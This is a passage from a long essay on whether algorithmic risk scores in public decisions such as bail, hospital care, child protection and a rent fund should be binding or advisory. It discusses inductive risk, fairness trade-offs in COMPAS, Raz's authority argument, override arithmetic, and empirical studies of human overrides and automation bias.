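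Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. The threshold formula is a version of it in which someone has assigned a number to each of the two mistakes.

Rudner considered the objection that scientists need only report a probability and can let others decide what to do about it. A bare score of 0.31 looks like such a report. He answered that anyone who reports a probability of 0.31 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.31, and so has already judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they can't avoid value judgments in practice.

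Even if Rudner's critics are right, their objection shows only that the score is neutral. When the software gives staff only a score such as "0.31", the officer makes the value judgment, but when it prints "refuse", someone has already made that judgment. If the output is binding, nobody who handles Dunne's case can change it.

### Accurate about the wrong thing

The argument also assumes that the system predicts the event that matters. A well-known case from American hospitals shows that a system can be very accurate and still predict the wrong event.

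*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial risk score that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-care programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

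The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the following year. It didn't use race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found almost nothing wrong.

But the programme was for people with complex health needs, and the researchers found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Citing earlier studies, the researchers say the likely reasons include poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. They then simulated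 replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

If hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, using predicted spending to measure need will understate Black patients' needs, even if the prediction is perfect.

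Cost was a reasonable thing to predict, because the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers keep good records of what they pay. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models to predict total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. All three models predicted each of these outcomes reasonably well. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. An agency that compared those two models only on accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either, although the choice nearly doubled Black patients' share of the places.

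The hospital's doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. So a badly chosen target can affect decisions even when the output is only advisory.

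Part of this was a mistake that people of any politics could recognise, because a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients should not rank them by cost. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

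The new target is better, but it isn't value-free. A count of chronic conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. A model of avoidable hospital costs favours people likely to end up in an emergency room over people who suffer quietly at home. Doctors who agree about all the medical facts could still disagree about which of these patients should come first.

### Fair by which measure

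The best-known dispute about whether an accurate score is fair to every group began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that both claims were correct and that one led to the other.

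Her proof uses four quantities, each of which an analyst measures separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate: the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the proportion of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate: the proportion of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rates high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the proportion of people who reoffend but whom the tool rates low-risk.

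They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

People who reoffend are a proportion *p* of the group, and the tool correctly rates 1 − FNR of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings, as a proportion of the group, by the proportion of people who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

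Suppose one tool rates two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A but only a fifth of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| FNR | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| FPR | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

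The equation gives false positive rates of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.05 for group B. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B. The difference in base rates produces this gap even if the designers were neither prejudiced nor careless.

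In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, then by the equation the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller proportion of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the White defendants who did.

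Designers can equalise the false positive rates, but they have to accept a worse result on another measure. To lower group A's rate to 5% with the same PPV, the tool could rate only 100 people in that group high-risk, 75 of them correctly, and would miss 85% of the group's reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated from the Broward data that equalising the rates this way would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Alternatively, both groups could have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%, but a high-risk rating in group B would then be right only 43% of the time.

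Chouldechova thinks letting positive predictive value differ between groups may be the best option in some cases, and notes that designers could do this by setting a separate cut-off for each group. But a court that used separate cut-offs for Black and White defendants would treat people with the same score differently because of their race. It would bring error rates closer to equal by no longer applying the same cut-off to everyone, so a court can't simply promise to be neutral in both senses.

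The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal or the predictions were perfect, but existing pretrial tools are far from perfect. The recorded base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders never appear in the records. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a fairness test that relies on those records may give misleading results.

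How much these differences matter depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova analyzed a sentencing policy in which the score alone decides between a mild and a severe penalty, much as a binding output would. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the gap between their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk rating means twelve months in jail and a low-risk rating means none, group A's members who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.4 months, and group B's serve 0.6.

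In the rent fund, a high score brings a grant, so the more serious mistake is giving a low score to someone who then loses her home. A council might care more about equal false negative rates for that reason, but it would first have to decide which mistake does more harm.

Equal error rates would not settle the argument. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Someone could still object to jailing people for crimes they haven't committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. Narayanan regards fairness measures as diagnostic tools that may reveal a discriminatory system. He calls the hope that they can take the politics out of such decisions a mirage, because there is often no neutral way to divide scarce resources.

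### Open choices and hidden ones

Supporters of binding output can reasonably reply that officials make the same choices in their heads. If one judge detains a defendant with a risk of 0.6 and another releases a similar defendant, they are weighing liberty against safety differently, and neither has to disclose the weights. Magistrates in Harris County often disagreed about similar cases. A single judge's weights may also change within a week. Judges in the New York bail study released very high-risk defendants nearly as often as much less risky ones, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed weighting.

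Solove and Matsumi are sceptical of this line of reasoning, which they call the "Awful Human Argument" in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that algorithms can eliminate "noise", meaning unwanted variability in judgments.

A legislature could write into law, as no group of judges does, that wrongful detention counts as four times as bad as a missed crime, and that courts may therefore detain only people who score above 0.8. Newspapers could attack the number, and the next parliament could change it. Rudner wanted something similar from scientists, since he thought objectivity consisted at least partly in being precise about one's value judgments.

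An explicit system is also easier for critics to examine. Narayanan doubts that statistical measures of fairness can do much to prevent injustice, but accepts that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the hospital's problem to its source because they had the inputs, the scores and the target, whereas they could not have traced a similar problem through the unrecorded impressions of several hundred doctors.

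The reply has limits. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary, which makes them difficult for independent researchers to examine. A secret threshold may be more consistent than a judge's hunch, but it is no more open to debate. The threshold is also the easiest part of the design for a legislature to control. Solove and Matsumi argue that any scoring system involves judgments about what matters most and favours what is easy to measure. A parliament might well debate how much worse it is to jail an innocent person than to miss a crime, but probably not which court records the analysts should leave out.

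A single ratio is also crude, because detention harms some defendants more than others. A week in jail may cause one defendant to miss a few shifts at work and another to lose her job, her flat and custody of her child. The formula would give them different thresholds if someone entered these different harms, and a good judge may be making roughly this adjustment when she releases one and detains the other at the same risk. A legislature could decide that equal treatment matters more than these distinctions, but that would be another value choice, which would help some defendants and harm others.

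The reply gives good reason to call the application of an algorithm's output impartial, because a binding output can apply one openly chosen ratio to everybody, regardless of who is on duty. But the reply also depends on the output being political, since elected representatives would have no reason to set the threshold if the evidence already fixed it.

The same distinction affects what a council can honestly tell the people it turns down. It could tell Dunne that it had used the same published cut-off for her as for everyone else and that no officer's opinion of her had affected the result, but it could not truthfully say that the data had made the decision.

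## The case for following the output, and what happens when people override it

Suppose the council has debated its cut-off in public, and its system still predicts evictions better than its officers do. An officer sees "refuse" on Joan Dunne's file and disagrees. She could weigh the output against her own opinion, or put her opinion aside and follow the output. There is a philosophical argument for putting it aside, and economists have measured how accuracy changes when officials don't.

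### Raz on replacing one's own judgment

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to explain when one person should obey another. He thought an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The normal way to justify the authority is to show that those people will probably act on those reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A hiker who wants to get home before dark does better to follow a guide who knows the hills.

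Raz concluded that the hiker should let the guide's directive replace her own judgment rather than just add it to her other reasons. Suppose she forms her own view at every fork and then gives the guide's opinion some extra weight. She will be right as often as the guide when his opinion changes her mind, but less often when she still overrules him, because her sense of direction is worse than his. She would do better to follow him at every fork.

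The rent fund officer is in the same position as the hiker. Her job gives her a reason to spend the money on people who would otherwise lose their homes, and if the system is better than she is at finding them, she can do that better by following it. If the output were binding, she would have to follow it even when she was tempted not to.

The argument works only if the output reflects the reasons the official has. However accurately the hospital score predicted cost, it failed this test for doctors who wanted to find the sickest patients. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, but an official deciding about somebody else's rent has little claim to that exception.

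One objection is that even a better guide may sometimes be obviously wrong. Raz answered by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. If thirty whole numbers are added up and the total ends in a half, it is clearly wrong, though perhaps not by much. Another total may be off by thousands, and no one could tell without redoing the sum. An officer who corrects only clear mistakes doesn't have to redo the system's work, so she keeps most of the benefit of following it. In the rent fund, she might notice that a clerk had typed an extra zero in Dunne's income. Raz left open whether a clearly mistaken directive binds anyone.

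Other critics object that an output is evidence, and that a rational person weighs evidence together with what else she knows. Suppose the officer learns that Dunne's landlord has applied to the court, which the form doesn't record. Suppose also that, among tenants with Dunne's score, such applications are four times as common for those who later receive an eviction order as for those who don't. A score of 0.31 means odds of 0.31 to 0.69, or about 0.45. Multiplying by four gives odds of 1.8, or a chance of about 64%, well above the cut-off of 0.35. An officer who ignored the landlord's application because the system usually predicts better than she does would be making a mistake.

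The calculation works because the landlord's application is new information. If the officer raised her estimate of Dunne's chances because Dunne is two months behind on her rent, she would count the arrears twice, since the model has already used them. Raz's argument assumed that the person had no other relevant information, so it doesn't require the officer to ignore the landlord's application. It supports the narrower claim that the output should replace her opinion about the facts the system has used, though she may still add others.

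Officials may find that hard. They would have to know which facts the model uses and how much a new fact should count, and a real officer would have to guess the factor of four. If her guesses are bad enough, she would do better to ignore the new fact as well.

### The argument from noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, gave a different reason to prefer formulas. They distinguish noise from bias, which is an error that the judgments share on average. The two combine in a simple way:

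average squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose the right estimate of an applicant's chance of eviction is 30%, and three officers estimate 10%, 30% and 50%. They are right on average, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267. A system that always gives 36% has a bias of six points and no noise. Its squared error is 36, much lower than the officers' average, even though it is never exactly right.

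The officers' mistakes don't cancel out, because an undeserved grant to one tenant doesn't help another whom an officer wrongly refused. Letting officers override the output freely brings the noise back, since each will depart from it in different cases and for different reasons.

Some apparent noise may reflect knowledge, however. When magistrates in Harris County departed from their usual pattern, the hearing records often contained a fact that the database lacked. An office can also reduce noise without an algorithm by averaging several independent opinions. With five officers per file, the squared error in the example would fall from 267 to about 53, but this is still higher than the system's and costs five salaries. A system without noise also repeats its bias in every similar case, so the argument depends on somebody having checked that the bias is small.

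### What an override does to accuracy

For any decision with two possible answers, such as grant or refuse, simple arithmetic shows how good officials have to be at choosing when to override the algorithm.

Suppose officials override a share *r* of all outputs, and a share *q* of those outputs was wrong. When they reverse a wrong output, the decision becomes right, which adds *rq* to the share of correct decisions. When they reverse a right output, the decision becomes wrong, which takes away *r*(1 − *q*). The change in accuracy is therefore

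*rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1).

If the system is right 85% of the time and officials override 20% of its outputs at random, *q* is 15%, the system's error rate. Accuracy changes by 0.2 × (0.3 − 1) = −0.14, so it falls from 85% to 71%. The table shows this case and three others for 1,000 decisions.

| Overrides | Outputs that were wrong (*q*) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy afterwards |
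|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, at random | 15% | 30 | 170 | 71% |
| 200, chosen fairly well | 50% | 100 | 100 | 85% |
| 200, chosen very well | 70% | 140 | 60 | 93% |
| 20, only when nearly certain | 95% | 19 | 1 | 86.8% |

Overriding improves accuracy only if *q* is above 50%. In the second row, officials are more than three times as good as chance at finding the system's errors, but their overrides do not change overall accuracy.

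An officer who overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it in effect makes every decision herself. To illustrate Raz's argument with numbers, suppose the system is right 85% of the time, she is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 290 times, and she will be right in 120 of those, so *q* is 41%. Her overrides therefore lower accuracy from 85% to 80%.

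But Raz's argument leaves out how sure she is. If she is certain in only 50 of the 290 disagreements and is right in 40 of them, she can override the system in those 50 and follow it in the rest. Accuracy then rises to 88%, higher than either achieves alone. So a less accurate person can improve on a more accurate system if she is right in more than half of the disagreements where she feels certain.

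The system's advantage over people is often small. Sunstein, in a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, notes that in the median study formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. If clinicians overrode such a formula in a fifth of cases, and the formula was wrong in 37.5% of those, they would erase its five-point advantage. They would do so even though they spotted its errors noticeably better than chance, since the formula is wrong in only 27% of all cases.

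### When one mistake is worse than the other

The break-even point is 50% when all errors are equally bad. Otherwise, it depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as the threshold for detaining a defendant did, and on which way the official changes the output.

The rent fund's cut-off of 0.35 implied that a missed eviction is about 1.9 times as bad as an unnecessary grant. On that view, changing refusals to grants pays once *q* is above 1 / (1 + 1.9), or about 35%, whereas changing grants to refusals pays only above 65%. Suppose officers turn 100 refusals into grants, and 40 of the applicants would have faced eviction. The officers have made 20 more errors than they corrected, so an auditor who counted errors would tell them to stop. But 40 × 1.9 is 76, which is more than 60, so by the council's own values they did well. (The calculation leaves out the people who miss out on a grant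 if the budget is fixed.)

The break-even point equals the cut-off because both come from the same two harms. Dunne, who scores 0.31, needs only a little extra evidence in her favour before an override makes sense, while an applicant who scores 0.05 needs a great deal. An office could use this to tell its staff in which cases their own knowledge is most likely to matter.

### The broken leg

Meehl, who started the comparison of clinicians with formulas, also described the best kind of override. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would override the equation.

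In this case *q* is close to 100%, because the fact is easy to verify and its effect on the prediction is obvious. The equation leaves it out because professors rarely break a leg on the day of a film, so the data contain too few cases to learn from. An equivalent case in the rent fund might be a landlord who has died and left the house to a daughter who has forgiven the debt.

Because such facts are rare, acting on them barely changes average accuracy. The last row of the table shows a gain of only 1.8 points, though it would mean a great deal to the 19 people whose results were corrected. Accuracy can fall when officials think they see broken legs more often than they occur. Suppose they make those 20 overrides per 1,000 cases and another 100 on hunches no better than chance. The good overrides add 1.8 points and the hunches subtract 7, so accuracy falls from 85% to 79.8%. An officer could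 remember all 19 successes and never learn that the overrides had lowered accuracy overall.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the effects of such overrides in a real court, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a points score for the risk of a new arrest, another for the risk of missing court, and a recommendation to release or detain. They could depart from the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases.

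Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers couldn't count how many overrides were mistakes. A judge may also override a recommendation because she is more lenient than the tool's designers, even if she agrees with its assessment of risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate, as in the contraction method, and counted missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct. They could estimate the algorithm's results because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

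The study therefore gives no figure for *q*. At a fixed release rate, a judge who releases someone the algorithm would jail must also jail someone it would release. The study measures whether these swaps led to more or less misconduct.

Judges' overrides mostly led to more misconduct. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of six points. They also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

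The judges might have been pursuing other aims, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only arrests for violent crimes, or the estimated cost of each offence to society. The law in that city also allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers replaced the simple algorithm with a model like the one from the New York bail study, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

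### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those very likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest, whom they call high-skill. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores and for similar defendants.

The two groups of judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. For each group, the researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts that the algorithm used. The extra information made the high-skill judges more accurate than their model and the low-skill judges less accurate than theirs.

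Most of the information judges used was in the written report, since they usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although both facts are weak predictors of risk. They were more willing to release people whom pretrial staff had flagged for reasons that did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the low-skill judges attached more importance to race, while the high-skill judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

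At the same risk score, low-skill judges were also about ten percentage points more likely to set cash bail. High-skill judges more often released people on conditions such as supervision or drug treatment. Some of their success may therefore come from helping defendants behave better rather than from predicting who would misbehave.

The study also contains a clear example of noise. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case is almost no guide to the next defendants, and the judge usually had not released that person. Yet low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, jailing more people after such a case did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

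The city would have had trouble letting only its best judges override the algorithm. Performance did persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of a judge's cases, but the researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Experience, a law degree and party affiliation didn't predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that is no basis for deciding who may override the algorithm.

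In this court, following the algorithm would probably have produced better results than the judges did, measured by the outcomes that mattered under its law. A defendant assigned to one of the best judges would have been worse off with the algorithm. The writer of Conversable Economist would accept that risk, and would prefer an algorithm if someone he loved faced a bail hearing before an unknown judge.

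### A trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about human discretion. They ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

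The score came from a regression model that estimated the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. The screen showed no proposed action, and the workers were free to make their own decisions.

When a score was available for a family, its children later had less hospital treatment of the kind doctors associate with maltreatment. An index of six such measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21% (p = 0.068). The total number of investigations didn't change. These results are encouraging but fairly fragile, because none of the six measures was significant at the usual 5% level by itself. The trial also found no clear effect on how many children were reported again or taken into care.

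The workers did not achieve this by following the scores, since children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the workers from searching old records and left them more time to consider the new allegation in the light of the family's history.

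The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law ruled that out. An allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a complaint about a family with a long history may not amount to abuse in law. Grimon and Mills instead simulated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that no child whom workers had investigated but who scored below the top 30% would have been worse off without a visit.

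In the simulation, people with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone under assumptions the researchers consider realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract claims that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the score helped the workers, which comes from the experiment itself.

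They also considered a milder rule that would force the county to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children who scored 20 and whom workers did not investigate, harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers didn't have the score, and only about 0.1 above when they did (p = 0.070 for the difference). Compulsory investigation might have helped when workers lacked the score, but workers who had it seem to have already found most of the endangered children.

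### Pooling the experiments

One court and one county could both be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

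People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), but when people were better alone, it did better than both (*g* = 0.46). This last result qualifies Meyer's summary of the research, that a person with an aid never does better than the better of the two alone.

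One set of experiments shows the split neatly, since it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A review is either fake or genuine, so the override formula applies. Accuracy fell by four points, which means most overrides were mistakes. If people overrode a fifth of the answers, *q* was 40%. The AI made 27 errors per hundred bird pictures, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, and this nearly follows from the formula.

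The hotel review task is the relevant one for the argument about binding output, because it resembles the situation of a public body that has shown its system to be more accurate than its staff. In experiments of this kind, human involvement reduced accuracy on average. However, the results varied a great deal between experiments, and many participants were students or people recruited online, not officials with years of practice.

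Better AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, such as language models, and drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some details may therefore be wrong, but it would take many errors to reverse both findings, which closely match the earlier ones.

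### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. The child protection trial found that workers who had a score did better than workers who didn't. The bail study compared judges who had a score with the score alone, and most judges did worse. Both results fit the pooled experiments, and both could be true of the same office. An agency deciding whether to buy a system needs the first comparison. If it already has a system and is deciding whether to make the output binding, it needs the second, which the child protection trial could only simulate.

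The studies also differ in how much the people knew that the algorithm didn't use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a judge's prediction as depending on recorded facts, relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, and noise. Judges can improve on the algorithm only if the missing facts improve their predictions more than the noise worsens them. In the bail court, a judge worked mainly from a short written report, much of which the algorithm had already used. The social workers had the new allegation in every case, important information that the tool was, in effect, designed to leave out.

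A model that used the text of the allegation might predict better but leave the workers with less to add. Grimon and Mills suspect that giving an algorithm more data doesn't always help when people make the final decision. An agency that intended to make the output binding would want the model to use the text.

The two offices were also trying to do different things. A bail judge in that city had one lawful aim, and the score directly predicted the outcome relevant to it. The child protection score predicted which children would end up in foster care, but the workers wanted to know which children an investigation would help. Many families with the highest scores had been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have achieved little. Officials who override a score are not necessarily making a mistake if it predicts something somewhat different from what they need to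 know.

Teamwork may also have mattered, since five people discussing a case are likely to be less erratic than a judge working alone. The trial can't confirm this, because the county always used teams and didn't randomize their size.

Research from other professions is just as mixed. According to Angelova and colleagues, hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and many doctors' departures from guidelines on irregular heartbeats were no better than random. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

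People may also be able to learn to override well if they find out how their decisions turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In most of those experiments, participants were never told whether they had been right. Results were somewhat better when they were told, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they didn't.

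Angelova and colleagues also suggest telling judges which of the defendants they released later missed court or committed a crime. Judges would then learn about their mistaken releases but not their mistaken detentions. Similarly, a rent fund officer who overrides the decision to refuse Dunne would never learn whether she would have kept her home without the fund's help.

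## Whether a recommendation stays a recommendation in practice

The override calculations were based on the assumption that an officer who sees "refuse" on Joan Dunne's file will read the file, form a view and then decide whether to change the result. People who want algorithmic output to stay advisory make the same assumption. If officers just accept the output, the rent fund's recommendations are binding in practice.

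An officer might let the refusal stand for at least three reasons. She may believe the system is more accurate about evictions than she is. She may have no time to look further, or nothing in the file that would reveal a mistake. Or she may think the refusal is wrong but worry about what her manager will say if she pays Dunne and the money is wasted. Better training might help with the first problem and more staff with the second, but neither would do much about the third.

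### Belief in the system

On Raz's argument, an officer should often defer to a system that predicts better than they do. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* only for the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows it to be wrong.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for this bias by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In two experiments, they found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. That leaves open whether people defer too much to advice of any kind.

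*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, although that comparison depends partly on how often the advice was correct. The experiment covered only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. An officer in the rent fund could also make an error of omission, by never opening a file because the system did not flag it.

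However, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected participants' judgments of defendants accused of various crimes. Together, these experiments give little reason to think that most people trust algorithms blindly, but an office that handles thousands of files would still get regular errors from those who sometimes do.

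### Too little to go on

An officer can correct a mistake only if she can detect it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, many of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

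People who could adjust the estimates did so 63% of the time, so they didn't simply accept them. But the average error rose from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. Participants were slightly less likely to adjust estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles than the rest (60% against 64%), and when they did, they made smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an emergency brake.

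The four-point gap is small, and the task may explain it. Participants had only the information the model used. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, the model's estimate was badly wrong, but nothing on the screen could have warned participants. They might have done better with a teacher's report that was not part of the model's data. The experiment is therefore a rather harsh test of human judgment in general, but a fair test of judgment in an office that gives its staff only the application form and the score.

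Participants also showed a small sign of automation bias. When they did change an estimate, they changed it less if it came from the model than if it came from another person, although the two sources' estimates were almost identical.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Fear of blame is harder to study, because a judge who follows a recommendation to protect herself makes the same decision as one who believes it is right. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) was able to partly separate these motives in Kentucky, where judges had risk predictions before they had recommendations.

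Kentucky's pretrial service used a checklist, mostly about criminal record, to give each arrested person a score from 0 to 24. An officer then described the case to a judge by telephone and could say whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, a decision Albright calls "lenient bail". The law did not change the scoring and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as simple as "flight risk".

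In about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. The recommendation added no information to the scores, so it would not have changed the decisions of judges who used the scores purely as information.

Some of that rise could have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional before. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterwards, an increase of 6.2 points. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself widened the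 gap by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Because 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, this means the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

A second check uses defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them, from 66%. Belief in the system can hardly explain this rise, because any judge could see without a checklist that these defendants were low-risk.

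Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the release looks like her mistake, but after the law she could say that she had followed the state's recommendation. Departing from a recommendation can expose an official to more blame. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

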